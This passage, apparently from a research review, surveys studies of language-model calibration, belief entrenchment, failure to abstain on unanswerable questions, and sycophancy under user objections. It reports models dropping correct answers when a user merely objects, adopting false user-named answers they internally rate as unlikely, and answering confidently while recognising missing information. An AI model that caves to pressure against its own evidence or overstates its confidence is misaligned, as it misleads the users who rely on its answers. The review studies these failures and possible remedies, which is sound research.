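The model was slightly more miscalibrated when its context included only the steps that supported its answer than when it included no working. A one-sided argument can evidently make a model overconfident even when the model wrote it. But removing the rejected alternatives also removes evidence that the question was difficult. The test shows that stated confidence depends on the alternatives being in the text, but it doesn't show that the model has to search for them itself.

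Yoon and colleagues also gave ordinary chat models three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and the other two models improved by less. Forcing a reasoning model to continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve its calibration further. The reasoning models seldom stated confidence below 55%, so they remained overconfident on harder questions.

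This seems to conflict with the finding by Damani and colleagues that right-or-wrong rewards worsen calibration outside the training subject. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found that such training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased its overconfidence. That experiment used the model's non-thinking mode, in which it doesn't write out long reasoning before answering. These findings are compatible if considering alternatives lowers unjustified confidence while the reward raises confidence in general. The net effect would then depend on the model and how much it explores before answering.

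### Worse at declining questions that have none

Reasoning models do worse when the right response is not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Two reasoning models declined such questions 24% less often, on average, than the chat models they came from. This happened even in mathematics and science, where their training had made them more accurate.

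Raising the reasoning budget of one of the reasoning models from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on one dataset it became worse at abstaining. The reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite. In the open Tülu 3 checkpoints, SFT and DPO generally improved abstention, and RL with verifiable rewards then reduced it. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT.

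Later models show the same weakness. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. All of them were worse at abstaining than at answering. The chat versions were better at abstaining overall, but the difference came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but continued reasoning afterward.

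Researchers trained four small reasoning models by rewarding the right final response and penalising any reasoning that continued after the model had established whether the question was missing information. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, and about 60% were unanswerable, so the models may partly have learned to recognise that kind of question.

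This loss is compatible with the better calibration that Yoon and colleagues found, because grading answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for declining to answer, however well calibrated the model is.

### The Martingale Score

Tests of calibration and abstention both need an answer key. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a measure that doesn't. It rests on a rule of rational belief: you should not be able to predict the direction in which you will change your mind. Someone who is 70% sure now and expects to be 80% sure tomorrow already has a reason to be 80% sure. Evidence may well move them, perhaps to 90% or to 50% with equal chances, but the average must be the 70% they started from. If $b$ is the starting belief and $\Delta b$ the change, then

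$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale. The score $M$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes across many questions:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M\,b + \epsilon, \qquad M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \bar b)}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}$$

A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to those which start low. The researchers call this belief entrenchment. Take four questions on which a model starts at different levels of belief:

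| Starting belief | Change in an entrenched model | Change in an unentrenched model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 points | +10 points |
| 40% | 0 | −10 points |
| 60% | 0 | −10 points |
| 80% | +10 points | +10 points |

The average starting belief is 0.5, so the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20. For the entrenched model, the numerator is 0.03 + 0 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.06, which gives $M = 0.3$. For the other model, the numerator is −0.03 + 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.03 = 0, so $M = 0$ even though its beliefs moved more.

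He et al. applied the score to forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The table gives the scores for step-by-step reasoning with no special instructions. All but GPT-4o's forecasting score differ significantly from zero.

| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
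| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

These figures are for a single reasoning step. A score of 0.10 means that a belief that starts 50 points higher rises 5 points more in that step, and the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Across all prompts, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the table, was significantly less entrenched than the other models in an analysis that combined every condition. This agrees with the calibration results, but it comes from only one reasoning model.

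Prompts had a clear effect only in forecasting, where the average score was 0.062 with a prompt to argue only for the model's existing view, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.018 with a prompt to consider that it might be wrong. On paper decisions, three models had negative scores under the prompt meant to entrench them. Having two copies of a model debate reduced entrenchment overall, and no forecasting score from a debate differed significantly from zero. But GPT-4o's score on paper decisions rose from 0.073 to 0.189.

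In forecasting, the models, prompts and methods with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. When the score was near zero, the Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, and when the score was 0.04, the Brier score was worse than that. This is a correlation across conditions, and the researchers did not find it for paper decisions.

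The measure would give a score of zero to a model that raised every belief by five points, even though that change is perfectly predictable. The beliefs also come from GPT-4o, which read each step of the working as an outside observer and gave its own probability, so a positive score could partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to persuasive text. Two people's ratings of small samples agreed well with GPT-4o's (correlations of 0.72 and 0.88), but human readers may be persuaded in the same way.

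Noise in the ratings causes a different error. If a starting belief is recorded too high, the change that follows looks too low, which lowers the score. Suppose true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and independent rating errors have a variance of 0.01. A perfectly rational model would then score −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. This bias makes entrenchment harder to detect, so it cannot explain the positive scores.

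Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, corrected for it and found that five frontier models overreacted to new data, the opposite of entrenchment. The models chose laboratory experiments over several rounds and received real results after each. Their corrected scores were negative in every round, which indicates overreaction, and most negative in the first.

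In the study by He and colleagues, models reasoned without receiving new information, while Akke and colleagues kept supplying new results. Models may therefore give too much weight to whatever is in their context, whether that is their own argument or new data. Akke and colleagues also found that the models kept choosing experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, although 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploring. When the researchers removed the list, the models explored again.

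### Why a first answer survives long reasoning

A model can reason at length and still return to its initial answer because that answer was fixed before the reasoning began, because the model couldn't find the mistake, or because its training didn't reward changing answers it was uncertain about.

Several studies have found that a model's internal state can encode its answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple probe could predict the final answer from the hidden state at that point, and steering the state along the probe's direction changed the answer far more than equally large changes in other directions. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues did the same with decisions about whether to use a tool. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the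 reasoning that followed often justified the reversed decision. This is good evidence of rationalisation, because the researchers' steering, rather than the stated reasons, caused the reversal.

But a model that holds an answer from the start is not necessarily rationalising, since it may simply know the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that in many workings the model considered other answers with high confidence before reaching a point after which further steps seemed to have no effect. The working before that point was useful, and much of the confirmation that Kang and colleagues counted may come after it. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the working was often sound but the model kept to its early answer regardless, so in such cases a better argument would not be enough to change the answer.

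Lack of knowledge explains more of the uncorrected errors on hard questions. Reviews corrected most errors on SAT problems, where a model can test its answer, but few on Humanity's Last Exam, where it often can't. Across BBEH tasks, reviews helped more when answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65).

The clearest evidence of training's influence comes from unanswerable questions. The models detected the missing information early and expressed doubt in their working, so their failure to abstain was not due to ignorance or to simply arguing for a first guess. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. New rewards improved abstention in one experiment and revision in another, without giving the models any new facts about the test questions. Rewards may also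 contribute to rationalising, because when only the final answer counts, working that defends a lucky guess gets the same reward as working that led to the answer.

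## How models respond to objections and new evidence

Chat models are more confident in an answer when it is shown as their own, but they also abandon correct answers when a user merely questions them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured both tendencies in one experiment.

The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city and was right about three-quarters of the time. A second prompt then either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The same prompt included a response from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made it agree, disagree or give no answer. They tested every combination on 2,000 questions. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters,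 corrected with a temperature of 3.3, so the model's initial confidence never appeared in the conversation.

The last two columns of the table give the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence Bayes' rule would give, so positive figures mean overconfidence. The 12% follows from the average below it.

| Advice | Changed its answer, answer hidden | Changed its answer, answer shown | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, shown |
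|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

The model changed its mind 32.5% of the time when its own answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when the answer was shown. When there was no advice, seeing its answer gave the model no new information about the city, but left it 21 points too confident. The third row shows the opposite error, in which the model lost far too much confidence when its answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed.

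### What Bayes' rule allows

Suppose the model holds its answer with confidence $p$, and an adviser who is right with probability $r$ names the other option. The model should then hold

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}$$

If a model is 0.8 confident in its answer and an adviser who is 70% reliable ($r = 0.7$) disagrees, its confidence should fall by 17 percentage points, to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. If the adviser agrees, $r$ and $1-r$ change places and the model's confidence should rise by 10 points, to 0.56 / 0.62, or 0.90.

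With the answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the rule, and agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. In the example, that average overreaction to opposing advice would lower the model's confidence by 43 points instead of 17, to 0.37. The model would then switch to an option that has only a 37% chance of being right.

The formula's result falls below 0.5 only if $p$ is less than $r$, so a model should change its answer only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. Gemma often switched when its confidence was well above the adviser's accuracy. For advisers who were 50%, 60% and 70% accurate, it changed at least half of its answers at confidence levels up to 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96, respectively. The prompt had stated that 50% was random chance, so advice at that level contained no information.

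When the answer was visible, Gemma still gave opposing advice twice the weight it should have, after accounting for the boost from seeing the answer. In the example, the advice would lower confidence by 34 points and seeing the answer would raise it by 21, leaving it at 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. The two errors nearly cancel, so the table shows only a small excess in that condition. The answer is always visible in ordinary conversations, so Gemma's response to disagreement could look almost reasonable in a test that never hid it.

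The errors do not cancel in every model. When given opposing advice, GPT-4o changed 87.9% of its answers if they were hidden and 83.8% if they were visible, and it ended 25 points underconfident in the visible condition. Its ratio for opposing advice was 2.44, compared with 3.40 for the larger Gemma model, Gemma 3 27B. o1-preview also changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (18.1%, against 42.6% when hidden), but its probabilities were not available.

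### Why a visible answer resists change

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for why models tend to keep an answer they can see. The simplest is that the model copies the answer without rereading the question. They gave the model an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its real answers, so it must have reread the question. It kept the remaining planted errors, although the advice sometimes supported them.

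Another possibility is that text in the prompt influences the model more than facts it has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence, like the earlier answer, was text the model could read. Showing the earlier answer still reduced how often the model changed its mind, from 33.2% to 17.2%.

Lastly, they told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect vanished, and the model changed 31.3% of the answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were shown. They conclude that the model sticks to its own answer in particular, which agrees with the evidence on ownership bias. The control is not quite clean, because the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight. Moreover, Khullar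 and colleagues found that naming the author of a piece of code barely changed a model's rating of it.

A statistical model fitted to trivia questions, which gave separate weights to a visible answer and to opposing advice, also closely described Gemma's behaviour on mathematics questions. The pattern is therefore not limited to questions about latitude.

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that deference alone can't explain their results, because a deferential model would overweight agreement as well as disagreement and would not become more confident when shown its own answer. But the advice in their experiment came from another model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how models treat objections from users.

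### Sycophancy, and the half that early tests left out

Most research on user objections has treated giving in to them as sycophancy. Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that sycophancy was common across commercial assistants and traced it partly to human raters who rewarded agreement. Also in 2023, Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment, in which they responded to a model's classifications with only "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that this changed 46% of the answers on average across ten models and seven tasks, and Tran reports that it lowered accuracy.

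Later models vary widely in how sycophantic they are. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared models within the same family and found sycophancy rates up to 81.4% lower in larger models and up to 21.6% lower in reasoning models.

The number of answers a model changes is a poor measure of harm unless corrections are counted separately from new errors. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the SycEval benchmark found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, but that most of the changes it counted were from wrong to right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses SycEval to track sycophancy through training, counts only changes from right to wrong, on the grounds that the others are not clearly errors.

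### When an objection raises accuracy

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured changes in both directions and varied how much the model could write before its final answer. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replied freely up to a length limit, and Lee read its final choice from the letter probabilities.

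Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $k$ the cave rate (the share of right answers abandoned) and $c$ the correction rate (the share of wrong answers repaired). As with self-checking, accuracy rises only if the gain, $(1-a)\,c$, exceeds the loss, $a\,k$, which means that

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}$$

Above this break-even accuracy, the model has too many right answers to lose.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | First accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) | Break-even accuracy |
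|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 | 93% |
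| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 | 63% |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 | 74% |

When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the objection did not help Qwen3-4B on MMLU. With a 1,024-token limit, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The longer limit mainly increased corrections and had much less effect on how often models abandoned correct answers. All three Qwen gains at the longer limit are statistically significant, but neither OLMo change is. Short limits cut off most replies mid-argument. Even at 256 tokens, 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies were incomplete.

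On ARC-Challenge, OLMo 2's initial accuracy was 76.6%, just above its break-even point of 74%, so its accuracy fell slightly. Qwen3-4B started with higher accuracy on the same questions but still improved, because it rarely gave up a right answer. The break-even point also varies with the questions. For Qwen3-4B it was 76% on MMLU and 93% on ARC-Challenge, so a developer can't predict from one test how the model will do on another.

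Some of the gain probably came from reasoning rather than from the objection. The models chose their first answer without reasoning and their second after up to 1,024 tokens of it, and step-by-step reasoning helps on many MMLU questions even without an objection. Lee didn't include a control in which the user asked for an explanation without objecting, so the experiment shows that an objection followed by reasoning can raise accuracy, but not how much the objection contributed.

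Low confidence doesn't explain every case of giving in to an objection either. After the objection, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

### When there is nothing to work out

The result reverses on short-answer recall questions. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and then varied the user's next message. The model had answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. In some messages the user objected, in others they named an answer, and in others they did both.

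| User's next message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

A bare objection cut accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. The cave rate was 60% and the correction rate 15%, which puts the break-even accuracy at 20%. Only a model that was wrong on four questions in five would have gained. (Most of the right answers "lost" after the user named the right answer are scoring errors, according to Tran.)

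The model changed its answer mainly because the user named a different one. Without the words "you are wrong", it accepted a correct answer almost as readily and a false answer more readily, perhaps because a plain statement looks less like a dispute. In every other full-size test of this kind, across several models and question sets, naming the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

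A model can recognize that an answer is doubtful without being able to correct it. The model kept all 81 wrong answers when first asked to answer again, and further requests up to the tenth turn corrected only three. Yet when the user offered the option of abstaining, the model took it on 94% of these questions, compared with 62% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it could partly tell which answers were weak. In four models, a sentence retrieved from a reference document corrected between 67% and 76% of such errors when it contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't.

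The model also seemed to rate some of the answers it adopted as unlikely to be true. When it replaced a right answer with the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the probability it gave its new answer averaged at most 0.15. Across all questions, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones as well after the objection (AUROC 0.86) as before it (0.85). Tran measured this in only one model, but it suggests that giving in to an objection can change a model's written answer more than its estimate of whether that answer is right.

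Lee's models could write longer replies and were given questions where step-by-step reasoning helps, while Tran's had neither advantage. Nobody has varied reply length and question type separately. Self-checking helped most when answers were easy to verify, which suggests that the type of question matters at least as much as the length of the reply.

### Losing a reason without losing the answer

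A user may also take back a piece of evidence without disputing the conclusion. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) built a small task to test this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so the model picks B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In a second version, B's score is not the highest, so the answer should change.

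Ten open models all answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Writing a brief explanation before answering raised the second figure to 74.5%. When the models answered directly, the gap was similar on a set of logic problems (81.3% against 30.9%), but on simple stories about who is where, they were slightly better at keeping answers than at changing them.

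Deference to the user can't be the whole explanation, because the user never suggests that B is wrong. In some of the written explanations, the model stopped considering the candidate who had lost priority, as if that candidate had been disqualified. Asking the same question twice may also suggest that the answer has changed. When the answer should have stayed the same, Llama 3.1 8B kept it 91% of the time, while Qwen3-14B kept it 17% of the time. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on these cases by an average of only 3.2 points across four sets of problems.

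### Debates and disappointing results

Opposition can also make a model more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions from assigned sides over three rounds, and each model privately estimated its chance of winning after every speech it gave. Since one side must lose, the estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or more.

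Differences in ability don't explain this, because models' confidence also rose when they debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50.0% and still reached 57.1%. Each model stated its confidence after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's latest one. This may explain part of the high starting level, but it can't easily explain the rise, because each model's view of the debate became more balanced. At the opening, it had seen only its own speech, and by the end it had seen three of its own and two of its opponent's.

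Gemma lost too much confidence when an adviser disagreed, whereas the debating models became more confident when opposed. A debater has to find fault with whatever the other side says, and its rebuttals stay in the context as further reasons for its own view. This one-sided task probably accounts for much of the increase, because confidence rose only about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when the models were prompted to consider why the opponent might win.

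A model that does badly at a task should also lower its estimate of its own ability. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, describes a 2025 study in which Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on quizzes, forecasts and a drawing game, and to estimate their scores again afterwards. People were overconfident at first but lowered their estimates afterwards, while the chatbots tended to raise theirs. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4.

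The comparison with people is striking, but it needs care because chatbots can use a poor performance as evidence only if they can recognize that it was poor. If Gemini couldn't tell what a sketch showed, it may also have been unable to tell that its guess was wrong, and each guess left a definite answer in the conversation that looked like a success. Telling the chatbots their scores before asking for the second estimate would show whether they fail to notice their mistakes or fail to learn from them.

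Even a full admission of error is weak evidence of better judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Brianne Lee, 2026), six models tried to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, compared with 33% for chance, and its average confidence was 88%. It had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. After learning the correct answers, it was also by far the most self-critical. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations and began 108 of them by thanking the user.

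The study shows that a model can fluently describe a bias while being strongly subject to it. It doesn't show that DeepSeek failed to learn from the correction, because each session started afresh and the model had no chance to apply what it had written. The study also used only three texts. Models can also apologize without changing their answers. In Lee's MMLU test, OLMo 2 opened about 80% of its replies by conceding the user's point but usually kept its answer.

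### One tendency or two

When Lee steered Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answer, caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but correction also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't improve. This is what we would expect if caving and self-correction both depended on a single readiness to change answers. The effect was weak in Qwen3-8B, and in OLMo 2 it was no larger than the effect of a random change.

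Steering would be more useful if a program applied it only to answers that were probably right. This would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points if the program had known exactly which answers were right, but using the best available estimate raised it by at most 0.4 points.

But Lee tested Qwen's steering on answers given without reasoning, and another of his tests suggests that keeping wrong answers and abandoning right ones are separate faults when models can reason. He trained a probe to tell which wrong answers a model would correct, and used it to predict which right answers the same model would abandon. With short replies, the probe improved on predictions from confidence alone in all three models tested. With full replies, it added nothing. The hidden states came from before the reply and were the same in both cases, so the difference arose from what the models did in the longer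 replies. When a model has to answer at once, it can only keep or change its answer, so the two faults look like one.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions accompanied by an unsupported claim from the user, a passage that supported a different answer, or both. Most existing remedies made models either less likely to yield to the user but more likely to ignore the passage, or the reverse. On Qwen3.5-9B, a method that filters the prompt reduced agreement with the user's false claims from 24.5% to 9.3%, but also reduced use of the passage from 50.5% to 31.3%. A method that strengthens the influence of context raised both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that a remedy for sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update.

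The proposed method has the model mark which words in the prompt are pressure and which are evidence, then reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the evidence. Agreement with false claims fell to 6.0%, and use of the conflicting passages rose to 60.2%. Adjusting attention to randomly chosen words instead made both results worse, so the improvement depended on telling pressure from evidence. The conflicting passages were false, and the model scored points for relying on them, so the test measures whether a model uses what it reads, not whether its final answer is correct.

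Training can also make models better at both revising answers that should change and keeping answers that should stand. Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on examples in which a withdrawn reason sometimes changed the answer and sometimes didn't. Every model was then right at least 98% of the time in both situations on new cases of the same task. The improvement carried over much less to other kinds of problems, with average gains of 2 to 6 points on answers that should stand, so the models may have learned the task more than a general skill.

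The evidence suggests two separate tendencies rather than one. Models give too much weight to their own answers when they can see them, and also to text that contradicts those answers. Gemma gave opposing advice about twice the weight it should have whether or not its own answer was visible, so the second error doesn't depend on the first. The balance between the two also differs by model, since seeing its own answer increased Gemma's resistance to opposing advice far more than it did GPT-4o's.

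A model's attachment to its own answers and its reaction to criticism partly offset each other, so correcting only one could make the model worse. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma was 9 points overconfident if it could see its answer and 30 points underconfident if it couldn't. If a developer removed only the attachment, a slightly stubborn model would become one that gives way far too easily.
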